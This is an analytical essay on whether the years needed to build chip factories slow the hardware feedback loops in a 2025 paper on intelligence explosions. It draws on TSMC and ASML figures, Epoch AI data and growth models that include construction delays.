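# The Fab-Construction Objection to the Chip Feedback Loops in "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion"

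## The three feedback loops and the objection about chip factories

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI doing the work that produces better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design a better successor. The classic scenario involves only software. In March 2025, three researchers at Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, extended it to hardware in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). The paper describes three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more chips. Each loop could in principle reinforce itself, because better AI does the next round of work better.

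The objection to the two chip loops is that chip factories take too long to build. A company that finds a more efficient way to run its models can install it on every chip it owns almost at once. To increase chip production, a manufacturer has to put up a building, fill it with machines that take other companies many months to make, secure the materials, and learn to run the plant well enough that most of the chips work. This takes three to five years, during which a developer that trains a new model every three months could go through twelve to twenty generations of software. The critic concludes that the chip loops must trail far behind the software loop and hardly deserve the word "explosion".

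Both sides accept the objection's premise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson co-authored, concentrates on software partly because developers can put an improved AI back to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware typically has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction.

### Why a chip factory takes years

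A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by an engineer who develops AI tools at a Samsung fab in the United States, describes how fabs are built and run. A leading fab costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Most of the cost is for the hundreds or thousands of specialised machines inside, which work in almost dust-free air and carry out the thousands of steps needed to turn a wafer into chips. Printing the finest features of a leading chip requires an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. After the fab is built, engineers still have to raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. They do this largely by trial and error, running wafers, looking for defects, adjusting the process and running more wafers. A single run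 can take months.

TSMC, the largest manufacturer of advanced chips, gives similar figures. On its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full output, with "no shortcuts". For example, TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but scheduled volume production there for the second half of 2027. In the transcript of the July call (TSMC, 2026), Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years, which also includes developing a new manufacturing process. That figure therefore applies to a new generation of chips, not to another fab that uses an existing process.

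Lack of money does not explain these delays. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion while building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan. Customers wanted more chips than it could make, and Wei had said in April that the company was already pressing builders and equipment suppliers to go faster. So the figures are good evidence of how long a well-funded, highly motivated company needs today, but weaker evidence of how long the job would take in the paper's scenario, where AI does the engineering and robots do the construction.

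### Three loops and three explosions

In the **software loop**, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training. The central example is the full automation of research and engineering at the leading AI companies. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improvements made after training take much less time.

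The **chip technology loop** raises the quality of chips without adding factories. The central example is AI doing all the cognitive research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML. Better chips allow larger training runs and more copies of each model, and the resulting AI does better semiconductor research. Fabs must first adopt the new technology and then print enough of the new chips to matter. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that this takes many months. They reason that NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months, so printing as many chips as already exist would take roughly a year. Some improvements, such as those that depend on new machines from ASML, take longer.

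The **chip production loop** raises the number of chips. Robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the fabs. The extra chips are used to train AI that designs better robots. The loop's characteristic delay is the years it takes to build new fabs, which is the delay the objection is based on.

Gains from each of the loops can be measured in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A tenfold gain in software efficiency counts the same as a tenfold gain in the number of chips, and either lets a developer train a more capable model or run more AI researchers.

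The paper names its three explosions after the loops that each one requires. In a software explosion, software improvements alone are enough for rapid, accelerating progress. An AI-technology explosion requires improvements in both software and chip technology, and a full-stack explosion also requires growth in chip production. The paper sets no exact speed at which progress becomes an explosion, so showing that a chip loop takes more than some number of months is not enough to refute it. It predicts that the software explosion could be the most sudden and that the full-stack explosion will be the least sudden, which is the same order as in the objection.

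Extra chips can only add to what software is already achieving, though this ranking can seem to imply that bringing in slow factories slows the process down. Davidson and colleagues explain in a footnote that "less sudden" compares different possible worlds. In one world, software is enough, and AI takes off within months while the fabs are still under construction. In another, software gains run out early, and rapid progress has to wait for better chips or more of them. The second world is slower because software falls short, and without the improved chip supply it would have no explosion at all. The time needed to build a fab is therefore no argument against a software explosion. The objection applies only to worlds where software falls short, and to what happens after a software explosion has levelled off.

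### Starting late, starting slow and staying slow

People who call the chip loops "slower" may mean that the loops would begin later, run slowly at first, or remain slow. The evidence for each claim is different.

"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" accepts that the chip loops start later, mainly because their work is harder to automate rather than because of construction time. Software research is the easiest to automate because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can see their own workflows and generate their own data about them. Chip research is more varied. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that do not develop AI, and checking a result often takes a physical experiment. Chip production adds manual work along the whole supply chain, and AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics. Even if AI mastered all three kinds of work on the same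 day, the software loop would complete its first rounds sooner.

Forethought's companion note, *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), also accepts the slow start. It gives chip production the smallest initial speed-up because fabs take years to build. For software, it cites estimates of a two- to twentyfold speed-up when the work is automated, which it describes as very speculative. A company's few hundred researchers could become the equivalent of millions without any new construction. Chip production may also start modestly because, by then, developers may already have been adding training chips very fast by taking a larger share of the world's existing output. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the shift can't continue indefinitely, but the robots would have to beat the growth rate it had inflated.

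"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" denies that the chip loops stay slow. It finds it plausible that a full-stack explosion would begin at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and end with effective compute doubling every few months or faster. Growth could speed up because each round of building adds proportionally more than the last, even though every fab still takes years to build, or because AI cuts the construction time itself. Shorter construction times matter a great deal for the most extreme outcomes, since Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero.

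The usual evidence for the objection supports the first two claims much better than the third. Wei's figure of two to three years describes present practice. The Samsung engineer makes a serious argument that progress will stay slow, because some steps have physical minimum times that no amount of intelligence can remove. But the engineer's forecast covers only the next two to three years. Assuming AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, along with capable humanoid robots, the engineer estimates that growth in leading-edge capacity would rise from 14% a year to about 17–18%, but calls the figure "ultimately a guess". Davidson and his co-authors could accept this forecast in full and still expect very fast growth later, because they also predict a weak effect in the first three years.

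### How much room each loop has

A feedback loop that starts slowly can still matter if it is far from its physical limits. "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" measures this distance in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute. Its main text gives about 12 for software, 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production on Earth. The total is therefore about 12 for a software explosion, 18 for an AI-technology explosion, which adds chip technology, and 23 for a full-stack explosion, which also adds chip production. Capturing all of the sun's energy from space would add another 9.

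The reasoning behind these numbers is in a second companion note, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025).

- **Software.** A human being learns over a lifetime with roughly 10²⁴ computing operations. The note supposes that a model of about human level would take 10²⁹ to train, which leaves five orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as a person. It then adds four to ten more for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, and takes the middle of the range.
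- **Chip technology.** Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule of energy. Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy cost of erasing information, would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹. Only about two of these six orders of magnitude are available within the current approach to making chips.
- **Chip production.** AI chips could take about 100 times their present share of the world's electricity, and solar power on Earth could expand the energy supply about 3,000 times. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 300,000.

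The software figure is the least certain, since it depends on a guess about a future model and a comparison with the brain. In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *Three types of intelligence explosion*, one commenter found the 13 orders of magnitude in the paper's summary implausible, arguing that evolution has already optimised the first years of human learning. An author replied that it did seem like a lot but was meant as an ultimate limit. Another commenter pointed out that the cost of chips, not energy, currently limits AI, so cheaper manufacturing could add gains that operations per joule doesn't measure. The authors agreed but stood by their combined total for the two chip loops. None of this helps the objection much, because if software has less room to improve than the paper supposes, more of the remaining progress has to come from chips.

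The two chip loops together have room to increase effective compute by about 11 orders of magnitude on Earth, or about 37 doublings. "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is about eleven years of progress at the recent pace. A process with 37 doublings left could spend the first few at the pace of ordinary construction and still have most of its growth ahead of it, whereas one with only three left would hit its ceiling before it had time to speed up. The authors care about a loop they expect to begin slowly because high limits give progress time to accelerate, which raises the top speed as well as the final level. The fastest rate they consider conceivable is a doubling of effective compute every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace, though they say regulation or technical limits could keep the real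 figure well below that.

### Warning time and power

The dispute matters first for how much notice societies would get. Chan and colleagues warn that a software-driven explosion could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to adapt to them or to agree on slowing down. A build-up of factories is much harder to miss. The Samsung engineer observes that fab construction and equipment orders would be visible years in advance. How useful those years are depends on the third claim. If the chip loops stay slow, governments can respond about as fast as they do to other industrial change. If the loops start slowly and then accelerate, the early years are the best time to prepare, and a government that expected the initial pace to last would waste them. Davidson and colleagues remark that strategists have given little thought to futures in which greatly superhuman AI arrives only after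 long delays and industrial expansion.

The type of explosion also affects who gains power. A software explosion would favour whoever already has the most AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely the United States, or possibly a single company if it pulled far enough ahead. In an AI-technology explosion, those owners would still have direct control, but they would depend on the countries that supply the semiconductor industry, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which would have considerable indirect influence. A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, because it would also involve mining, construction and energy. "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" argues that it is more likely than the other two to involve China and the Gulf states heavily, because they can expand industry quickly and have more permissive regulation. If fabs remain slow to build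 whatever AI does, the ability to expand industry quickly matters much less, and the only fast explosion left is the software one, which concentrates power most.

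## Which AI improvements have to wait for a new chip factory

Some chip improvements need only a new design sent to an existing fab, while others need machines that nobody has built yet. "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" puts both kinds in the chip technology loop and gives the whole loop a single delay of many months. The actual delay varies widely, depending on which physical step an improvement has to wait for.

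| Improvement | What has to happen first | Rough wait in 2026 | New fab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip design on an existing line | A fab prints the design and makes enough chips to matter | Weeks to start, months to the first chips, about nine months to match all existing AI chips | No |
| Process change in an existing fab | Engineers test the change on wafers and bring the yield back up | Months | No |
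| Better EUV machine | ASML develops and builds it, then fabs install it and adapt their process | Several years | Sometimes |
| More fabs using an existing process | A manufacturer builds, equips and ramps up the plant | Three to five years | Yes |
| More machines for new fabs | ASML and its suppliers raise their own output | One to two years for moderate increases, longer if suppliers need new factories | No, but sometimes a new supplier factory |

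### A new design on an existing line

Davidson and colleagues estimate the delay for new designs in a footnote. A fab can begin printing a new design within weeks, because the change requires new masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) but no new building. The first finished chips come out later, since a wafer can spend months in the fab. A few thousand better chips make little difference when the world already has millions of older ones, so Davidson and colleagues estimate how long it would take to match the existing stock, using the 12-month doubling time of NVIDIA's AI revenue as a rough answer.

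When chip production grows exponentially, the total ever produced doubles as fast as yearly production does. If yearly production doubles every 12 months, the next year's output therefore equals everything made before it. If production instead stayed at today's rate, matching the existing stock would take 1.44 times as long, or about 17 months.

Revenue is a poor measure of chip production, though, because it rises when NVIDIA raises prices and leaves out chips from other designers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, now provides better data in *AI chips*, which estimates the computing power of the chips sold. In October 2026 it estimated that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. With these figures, the footnote's 12 months becomes nine, or 13 if production stops growing. Epoch AI adds that growth had been roughly sixfold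 a year in 2023 and may still be slowing, although the evidence of further slowing is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of NVIDIA chips.

The stock of AI chips is therefore very young. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips sold in the past two years supply about 84% of all the AI computing power ever sold. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* likewise says that two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock. Old chips therefore delay a new design's effect on total computing power much less than they would in a mature industry.

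A better chip design also speeds up the growth of computing power before the new chips are as numerous as the old ones. Suppose AI found a design that doubled the computing power from each wafer, beyond the improvements already in the trend, and fabs switched to it at once. The world's AI computing power would then double in a little over five months instead of nine.

A single developer could move faster still. Davidson and his co-authors note that a leading training run needs only a small part of the world's chips, so companies can get a new design into training sooner by giving training a larger share. This concentration is already happening. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. That site had the equivalent of about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in September 2024, so the trend implies a record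 of roughly a million two years later. Broadcom shipped twice that much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 alone, in the TPU chips it supplies for Google.

AI has also shortened some of the design work that comes before printing. Google's AlphaChip arranges the blocks of a chip in hours, a job that can take engineers weeks or months, although other specialists have disputed how it compares with the best conventional tools. Layout is only one stage of design, and even if AI did every stage instantly, fabs would still need months to process the wafers and most of a year to produce as many new chips as already exist.

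### Getting more from fabs that already exist

The chip technology loop can raise the number of chips as well as their quality. Davidson and colleagues mention in another footnote that process improvements could let the same fabs produce more. The simplest way is to raise yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If engineers raise yield from 60% to 90%, the fab makes 50% more working chips without a new building. The gain is limited because yield cannot exceed 100%, and a mature process starts closer to that limit than a new one.

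Manufacturers can also upgrade the machines they own. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language transcript and summary of ASML's July investor call, records strong demand for upgrades that raise output in existing fabs. ASML offers these upgrades for all its EUV machines and for its immersion machines, an older kind of lithography tool that fabs use for coarser features. Its revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines was €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 30% of sales. That figure includes ordinary maintenance, so it is only a rough guide to the importance of upgrades.

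These improvements are the best answer to the objection that every gain in chip supply has to wait for construction, because they put AI's research to use within months in factories that are already running.

### When the improvement is a better machine

The objection is stronger for better lithography machines. In an online discussion of the paper by Davidson and colleagues, a commenter pointed out that the chip technology loop supposedly takes months, but improvements from ASML, which makes these machines, presumably take longer because they "often require building new fabs". One author replied, "Agreed!"

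The reply concedes a little more than the paper's appendix, where the authors write that ASML's improved machines "must be constructed and integrated into fabs before printing begins". A manufacturer can sometimes install the machines in a fab it already has, so it must wait for the machines but not for a new building.

ASML's newest EUV machines show how long this can take. They have a higher numerical aperture (NA), so their optics gather light over a wider range of angles and can print finer features. In October 2025, ASML (2025) reported that customers had already run more than 300,000 wafers on High NA machines. But ASML expected larger shipments only from 2028, more than two years later, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), which covers that month's investor call. Some of that gap may reflect customers' choices about when to switch, so it does not show how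 quickly ASML could deliver in an emergency.

The objection therefore applies more widely than the paper's summary table suggests. The table lists "years" only for the chip production loop, but part of the chip technology loop also takes years. That part could be large, because the current approach to making chips can provide only about two of the loop's six orders of magnitude. The other four would need a different approach, which fabs probably could not adopt without new equipment and, in many cases, new buildings.

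In a general reply in the paper's appendix, Davidson and colleagues argue that a loop need not move at the pace of its slowest part. They say AI will automate the quick parts first, and the resulting progress will shorten the slow ones. They add that the slow parts often contribute only a small share of the progress.

The reply works well for improvements that don't depend on each other. If a better design doubles a chip's performance, that gain doesn't require a new EUV machine. But the argument about small contributions doesn't help with ASML. "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" uses that argument to set aside basic materials science as the slow part of chip technology, and it lists ASML's research, along with chip design, among the larger drivers. For ASML, the paper's case therefore rests almost entirely on AI shortening the delay. Until that happens, existing machines limit how far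 chip design can advance.

### From an empty site to a working fab

New fabs have the delay the objection describes. The manufacturer first chooses a site and obtains permits. Contractors then put up the building and its clean room, toolmakers install the machines, and engineers run test wafers until the process works. Finally, the manufacturer adds machines and raises the yield until the fab reaches full output. For TSMC, getting from construction to full output usually takes three to five years. Some stages overlap, since a company can order machines long before the clean room is ready.

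Recent projects vary widely:

- **Kumamoto, Japan.** TSMC's joint venture took about two years and eight months from the start of construction in April 2022 to volume production in December 2024. The fab makes older types of chip, so it is a guide to fast construction more than to a leading-edge ramp.
- **Arizona, first fab.** TSMC started construction in April 2021 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later.
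- **Arizona, second fab.** Construction began in late 2022. With volume production due in the second half of 2027, this one will take nearly five years.
- **Ohio.** Intel broke ground in September 2022, but in February 2025 it moved the expected start of operations to 2030 or 2031. Intel wanted to match its spending to demand, so this example says little about how fast a company could build if it were in a hurry.

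All these periods run from the start of construction to the start of volume production. They leave out the time spent getting permits beforehand and reaching full output afterwards.

A finished building is useless without machines, and EUV machines are scarce. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 machines of the standard, low NA type. It planned to increase capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85 machines, and was investigating another 30% increase for 2028, to roughly 105–110. By October, ASML expected these increases to fall short of customers' demand in both years and was looking into a further expansion, Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. Customers were even eager to secure orders for 2030, according to Shilov (2026) in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*. A manufacturer without a place in the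 queue could therefore wait longer for its EUV machines than for its building, even though one machine takes less than four years to build.

Toolmakers can add some capacity without new construction. ASML said on the July call, according to StatementDog, that its planned increases relied on making better use of existing buildings and needed no new clean rooms. So it can raise output by about two-thirds in two years if its suppliers keep up. Larger increases would eventually require more factories for ASML or its parts suppliers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that automating the final assembly of a fab has a much shorter delay than automating "the machines that make the machines that make the EUV machines".

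### How AI chips can outgrow the fabs

Sales of AI computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year even though fabs take years to build. The industry association SEMI forecasts that capacity for advanced chips (the 7-nanometre generation and newer) will grow by only about 14% a year from 2024 to 2028. Better chips explain part of the difference. Most of the rest comes from making AI chips on wafers that would otherwise become chips for phones, computers and other products.

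Epoch AI estimates that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, and most of the growth came from shipping more chips. This is one quarter at one company, and a switch between chip generations can make a single quarter unusual, but new fabs could not have produced such a jump in three months.

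Taking a larger share works only until there is little left to take. If AI chips used a fifth of leading-edge wafers, their share could grow fivefold at most. If they used half, it could only double. A simple calculation shows how soon growth would have to slow:

1. Suppose better designs and processes raise the computing power from each wafer by 30% a year, and fab capacity grows by 14%. Together they multiply AI computing power by about 1.5 a year.
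2. To reach 2.5-fold growth, AI's share of wafers has to grow by a factor of about 1.7 each year.
3. Starting from a fifth of all wafers, AI would use every one of them after about three years. Starting from half, it would take about 16 months.
4. After that, sales of computing power would grow only 1.5-fold a year and double about every 21 months instead of every nine.

The 30% is an assumption, and other buyers would not give up every wafer, so the actual limit would come sooner. This limit matters because the footnote's estimate of 12 months and the newer estimate of nine both rely on a period when AI chips were taking over existing capacity. If that period ends before AI can automate chip research, a new design will take longer to spread, and the chip technology loop will be slower than recent sales suggest. Better chips and fuller use of existing fabs can still add to supply then, but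 a large increase in the number of chips has to wait for new fabs.

### When software has to wait for chips

The objection compares slow chip loops with a fast software loop, which it assumes can run at full speed on existing chips. But AI researchers test their ideas by training and running models, which takes computing power. If millions of automated researchers share a fixed number of chips, many may have to wait to run their experiments.

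Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, treats a fixed supply of chips as one of two main obstacles to a software explosion. The other is the time needed to train each new model. Past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, so some of the credit that usually goes to researchers may belong to the extra chips. Each new scale of computing may also have brought a fresh set of easy discoveries, which would run out if the number of chips stayed fixed.

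Eth and Davidson offer several ways round the problem. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can often run small experiments and extrapolate: OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could find bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on prompting, fine-tuning and other methods that need fewer large experiments. Each of these is plausible, but Eth and Davidson accept that having to rely on them could slow progress considerably.

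They express the effect through r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. Successive doublings therefore get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

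Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is about 1 to 4 without the limit on experiments, and about 0.5 to 2 after allowing for a fixed supply of chips. The reduction matters because the new range extends well below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. At r = 2, each later doubling takes 71% as long as the previous one, and the simple model reaches infinity in about three and a half months, though in reality physical limits would intervene. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the previous one, so four doublings take 15 months. Software would still become 16 times better, but progress would keep slowing. Eth and Davidson describe the question as open, and their lower range is based on judgement rather than measurement.

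A strong limit on experiments would shrink the gap between the loops, but only by slowing the software loop. Slow fab construction would then hold back AI progress as a whole. That would strengthen the critic's case against a sudden explosion but weaken the case for expecting software to advance much faster than hardware.

Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents grew faster because it also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, both of which have improved. If experiments depend mainly on raw computing power, the number of AI researchers the world's chips could run has grown about 1.8-fold relative to the computing power available to test their ideas. But some experiments consist largely of running agents, and those would benefit from the faster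 growth too.

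## How much a construction delay slows growth

Eth and Davidson use r to judge whether software progress would speed up, but r can also be estimated for chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate it for all three loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they present as a rough research note. The note contains the main argument that the chip loops would not stay slow.

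### The test for acceleration

For chips as for software, r compares doublings of output with doublings of cumulative input, which is all the work done so far.

Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. Input then grows by 2 units, or 1%. Once input reaches 400, growing by 1% takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40 to keep the same pace. When r is above 1, output more than doubles. If it has risen to 50, for example, input grows by 1.25% and the next doubling comes sooner. Davidson and colleagues give the human population as a historical case. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion.

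| Loops at work | Estimated r | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | About 1.2 (range 0.4–3.6) | 50% |
| Chip technology alone | About 4, before a last reduction for nearby limits | 65% |
| Chip production alone | Above 1 | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | Sum of the two | 75% |
| All three | Sum of the three | 90% |

The software estimate draws on measured efficiency gains, with r at about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. It also accounts for new capabilities and the limited computing power available for experiments.

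For chip technology, r was about 5 in the recent past, counting all spending on hardware research. AI would replace only the thinking, which the note puts at 60% of the input, so r falls to 3. Better chips allow smarter models as well as more of them, which roughly doubles r to 6. The estimate then drops to 4 because easy discoveries are made first, and drops further, by an unstated amount, because experts think the current approach to making chips is nearing its limits.

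Chip production has the highest probability of the three, even though its r may be only a little above 1. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement the robots make to their own technology raises r further. Scarcer raw materials would lower it, but innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The case for chip technology depends more on a historical trend continuing.

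"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" adds the r values of loops that run together. With r values of 0.6 for software and 0.7 for chip technology, progress would slow down if either loop ran alone but accelerate if both ran together. The values are correlated, since extra intelligence might be of little use in any kind of research. All the percentages leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the paper's overall probability of acceleration is lower.

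None of these estimates includes a time lag, so a critic cannot work out from r alone how many months a doubling takes. The value of r can be the same whether a factory takes a week or ten years to build. If chip technology had an r of 4 and its first doubling took a year, each later doubling would take 59% as long as the one before, and the tenth would take about three days. A wafer, however, spends months in the fab. Forethought accepts that physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration, but the model fails long before then because it assumes that every new chip starts work the moment AI has designed it.

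### Adding the delay

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, includes the delay in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts about how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The simplest version has one kind of capital, K, which stands for all factories and machines. Each unit of capital makes a units of new capital a year, and the new capital starts work τ years after the resources go into it:

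dK/dt = a·K(t − τ)

If capital grows at a steady rate g, this becomes:

g = a·e^(−gτ)

The last factor is the capital stock τ years ago as a share of today's. Work on the factories that open this year began τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. The faster the economy grows, the smaller it was then relative to today.

When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, the factor is close to 1 and g is close to a. When the lag is long, g is roughly ln(aτ)/τ. Large increases in productivity, a, then raise growth only modestly because a appears only inside the logarithm, while the lag, τ, divides the whole expression. This approximation has the right shape but overstates growth by about a third even when aτ is over 100, so the figures below come from the full equation.

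The right value for τ is less than the construction time, because builders commit resources gradually. Concrete poured at the start isn't used until the whole project is finished, but the last machine installed is used almost immediately. If spending is even, the average wait, or effective lag, is half the build time, which is 0.25 years for a six-month build and 1.5 years for a three-year build.

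Suppose a is 0.8 a year, close to what Binder's full model gives without delays. With six-month builds, growth is about 0.68 a year and capital doubles in 1.0 year. With three-year builds, growth is about 0.42 a year and capital doubles in 1.6 years, so making the build six times as long raises the doubling time by only 60%.

| New capital per unit of capital per year (a) | Doubling time with no delay | With six-month builds | With three-year builds |
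|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 1.6 | 5 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 8 | 1 month | 2.4 months | 6.7 months |
| 80 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 3.5 months |

The top row weakens the objection, because capital still doubles in well under three years even when each build takes three years. The lower rows give the objection more support, because they show that longer builds reduce the benefit of raising a. Doubling a raises growth by 76% with six-month builds but by only 48% with three-year builds. A hundredfold increase in a would cut the doubling time to a hundredth of its length if there were no delay, but with three-year builds the doubling time falls only from 20 months to 3.5.

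Real fabs have a longer delay than the one in the last column. TSMC usually takes two to three years to build a fab, which gives an effective lag of 1 to 1.5 years. If output climbs evenly over the one-to-two-year ramp-up, that adds another 0.5 to 1 year. With a total lag of 2.5 years, the high end of these estimates, the example economy doubles about every two years. Uneven spending changes these figures somewhat, since most of a fab's cost is machines that arrive late in the project, although their makers commit resources to them earlier.

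### Can growth accelerate if the delay never shrinks?

In the example, a is constant, but if r is above 1, a rises as the capital stock K grows. If r for chip production is 1.2, a grows in proportion to K to the power 0.2. "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" gives this loop five orders of magnitude of room to grow, over which a would rise tenfold.

With three-year builds, the doubling time would fall from about 20 months to about seven. With six-month builds, it would fall from a year to under three months. Using up all the room would take roughly 17 years in the slower case and eight in the faster one. The value of 1.2 for r is an assumption, but growth speeds up for any r above 1, even if every factory takes as long to build as the first. So the objection's third claim, that the chip loops stay slow, doesn't follow from construction time alone.

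A fixed delay does make very high speeds impractical. Rearranging the equation shows how productive capital would have to be to reach a given doubling time T:

a = (0.69 ÷ T) × 2^(τ/T)

For capital to double every six months with three-year builds, it would have to produce 11 times its own value each year, about 14 times as much as in the example. Doubling every three months would require it to produce about 177 times its own value each year.

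"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" considers a doubling every day or so the fastest conceivable pace. With an effective lag of one day, capital would need to make 1.4 times its own value daily, which is extraordinary. With a lag of ten days, it would need to make about 700 times its value daily. With six-month builds, the figure is more than 10²⁷ times, because the economy would double about 91 times during the average wait. Chip production cannot double daily unless the lag falls to about a day. Effective compute could still double daily for a while if software supplied nearly all the growth, since software gains don't require building a factory.

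Binder's own estimate for advanced technology is also slower than a doubling every day. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* designs a solar power system for fast reproduction, with thin plastic panels and batteries meant to last a single year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the system would produce enough energy to replace itself in about ten days. After including the energy needed to build the factories that make the system, Binder estimates that the energy supply could double in 13 days at best, or 16 with supply-chain and construction lags. Binder compares four designs, allowing for transfers of up to 12 days between production steps. None could double in much less than ten days, and the slowest would need about a month. Speculative nanotechnology that did everything locally might double in several days.

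These are limits on energy supply, and Binder thinks chips, robots and other complex machinery might be slower. Today, a semiconductor plant has to run for about 235 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy embodied in the plant, compared with 38 days for aluminium production.

### An economy with 398 industries

A single kind of capital is a crude model of an industrial economy, where a fab needs machine tools, machine tools need steel, and steel needs electricity. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tracks these links with US government input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. Binder combines the tables with data on each sector's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

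The model automates all labour but leaves other technology unchanged. Robots costing about $30,000 replace physical workers, and data centres do the cognitive work. Factories run around the clock, with realistic breaks for maintenance. Before any delays, the economy grows at 0.79 a year. Costlier mining and energy lower this to 0.70, and construction delays lower it further to 0.59, a doubling every 14 months. In the theoretical extreme, where no machine ever stops, delays reduce growth from 1.20 to 0.95, and output doubles every nine months. The delays cut growth by 16% in the slower case and 21% in the faster one, in line with the simple equation.

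These results assume an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. The six months is an effective lag, which corresponds to factories that take about a year to build, much less than a fab takes now. Binder also reports that, before adding the extra mining and energy costs and with equipment lags of about five weeks, raising the lag for structures from zero to two years lowers growth from 0.75 to 0.48 a year. This lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 17. A two-year effective lag corresponds to four-year builds, so this is a fair test of the objection as it applies to the whole economy. The effect is mild partly because structures make up only about half the capital, and the other half arrives quickly in the model.

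Reinvesting everything is unrealistic. Using a standard economic model of how much people choose to save, Binder gets growth of 0.32 to 0.57 a year, or doubling times of 2.2 to 1.2 years. Consumption therefore slows growth more than the assumed construction delays do. But the 2017 methods suit human workers, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects considerably faster growth once producers redesign them. For example, a fully robotic company needs no offices, and machines that last thirty years make little sense in an economy that doubles every year. Such redesign, using only existing or older technology, could shorten doubling times to four to eight months even with delays, though Binder is less sure of these gains.

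### Getting there from today's economy

The growth rates above are for an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines and metals, so it cannot start at that pace. Binder models the transition using a simplified, 71-sector version of the tables, holding people's consumption at its current level. Energy output is the best single measure of progress because everything else depends on it and it is slow to expand.

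With no delays and factories running around the clock, energy output first doubles after 2.4 years. Average lags of 0.3 to 0.5 years across all capital increase this to about four years. A half-year lag thus adds more than a year and a half, probably because the economy has to build machines that make machines, then factories, then power plants, with a wait at each step. The doubling time rises roughly linearly with the lag, and if that continued to an effective lag of 1.5 years, the first doubling would take about seven years.

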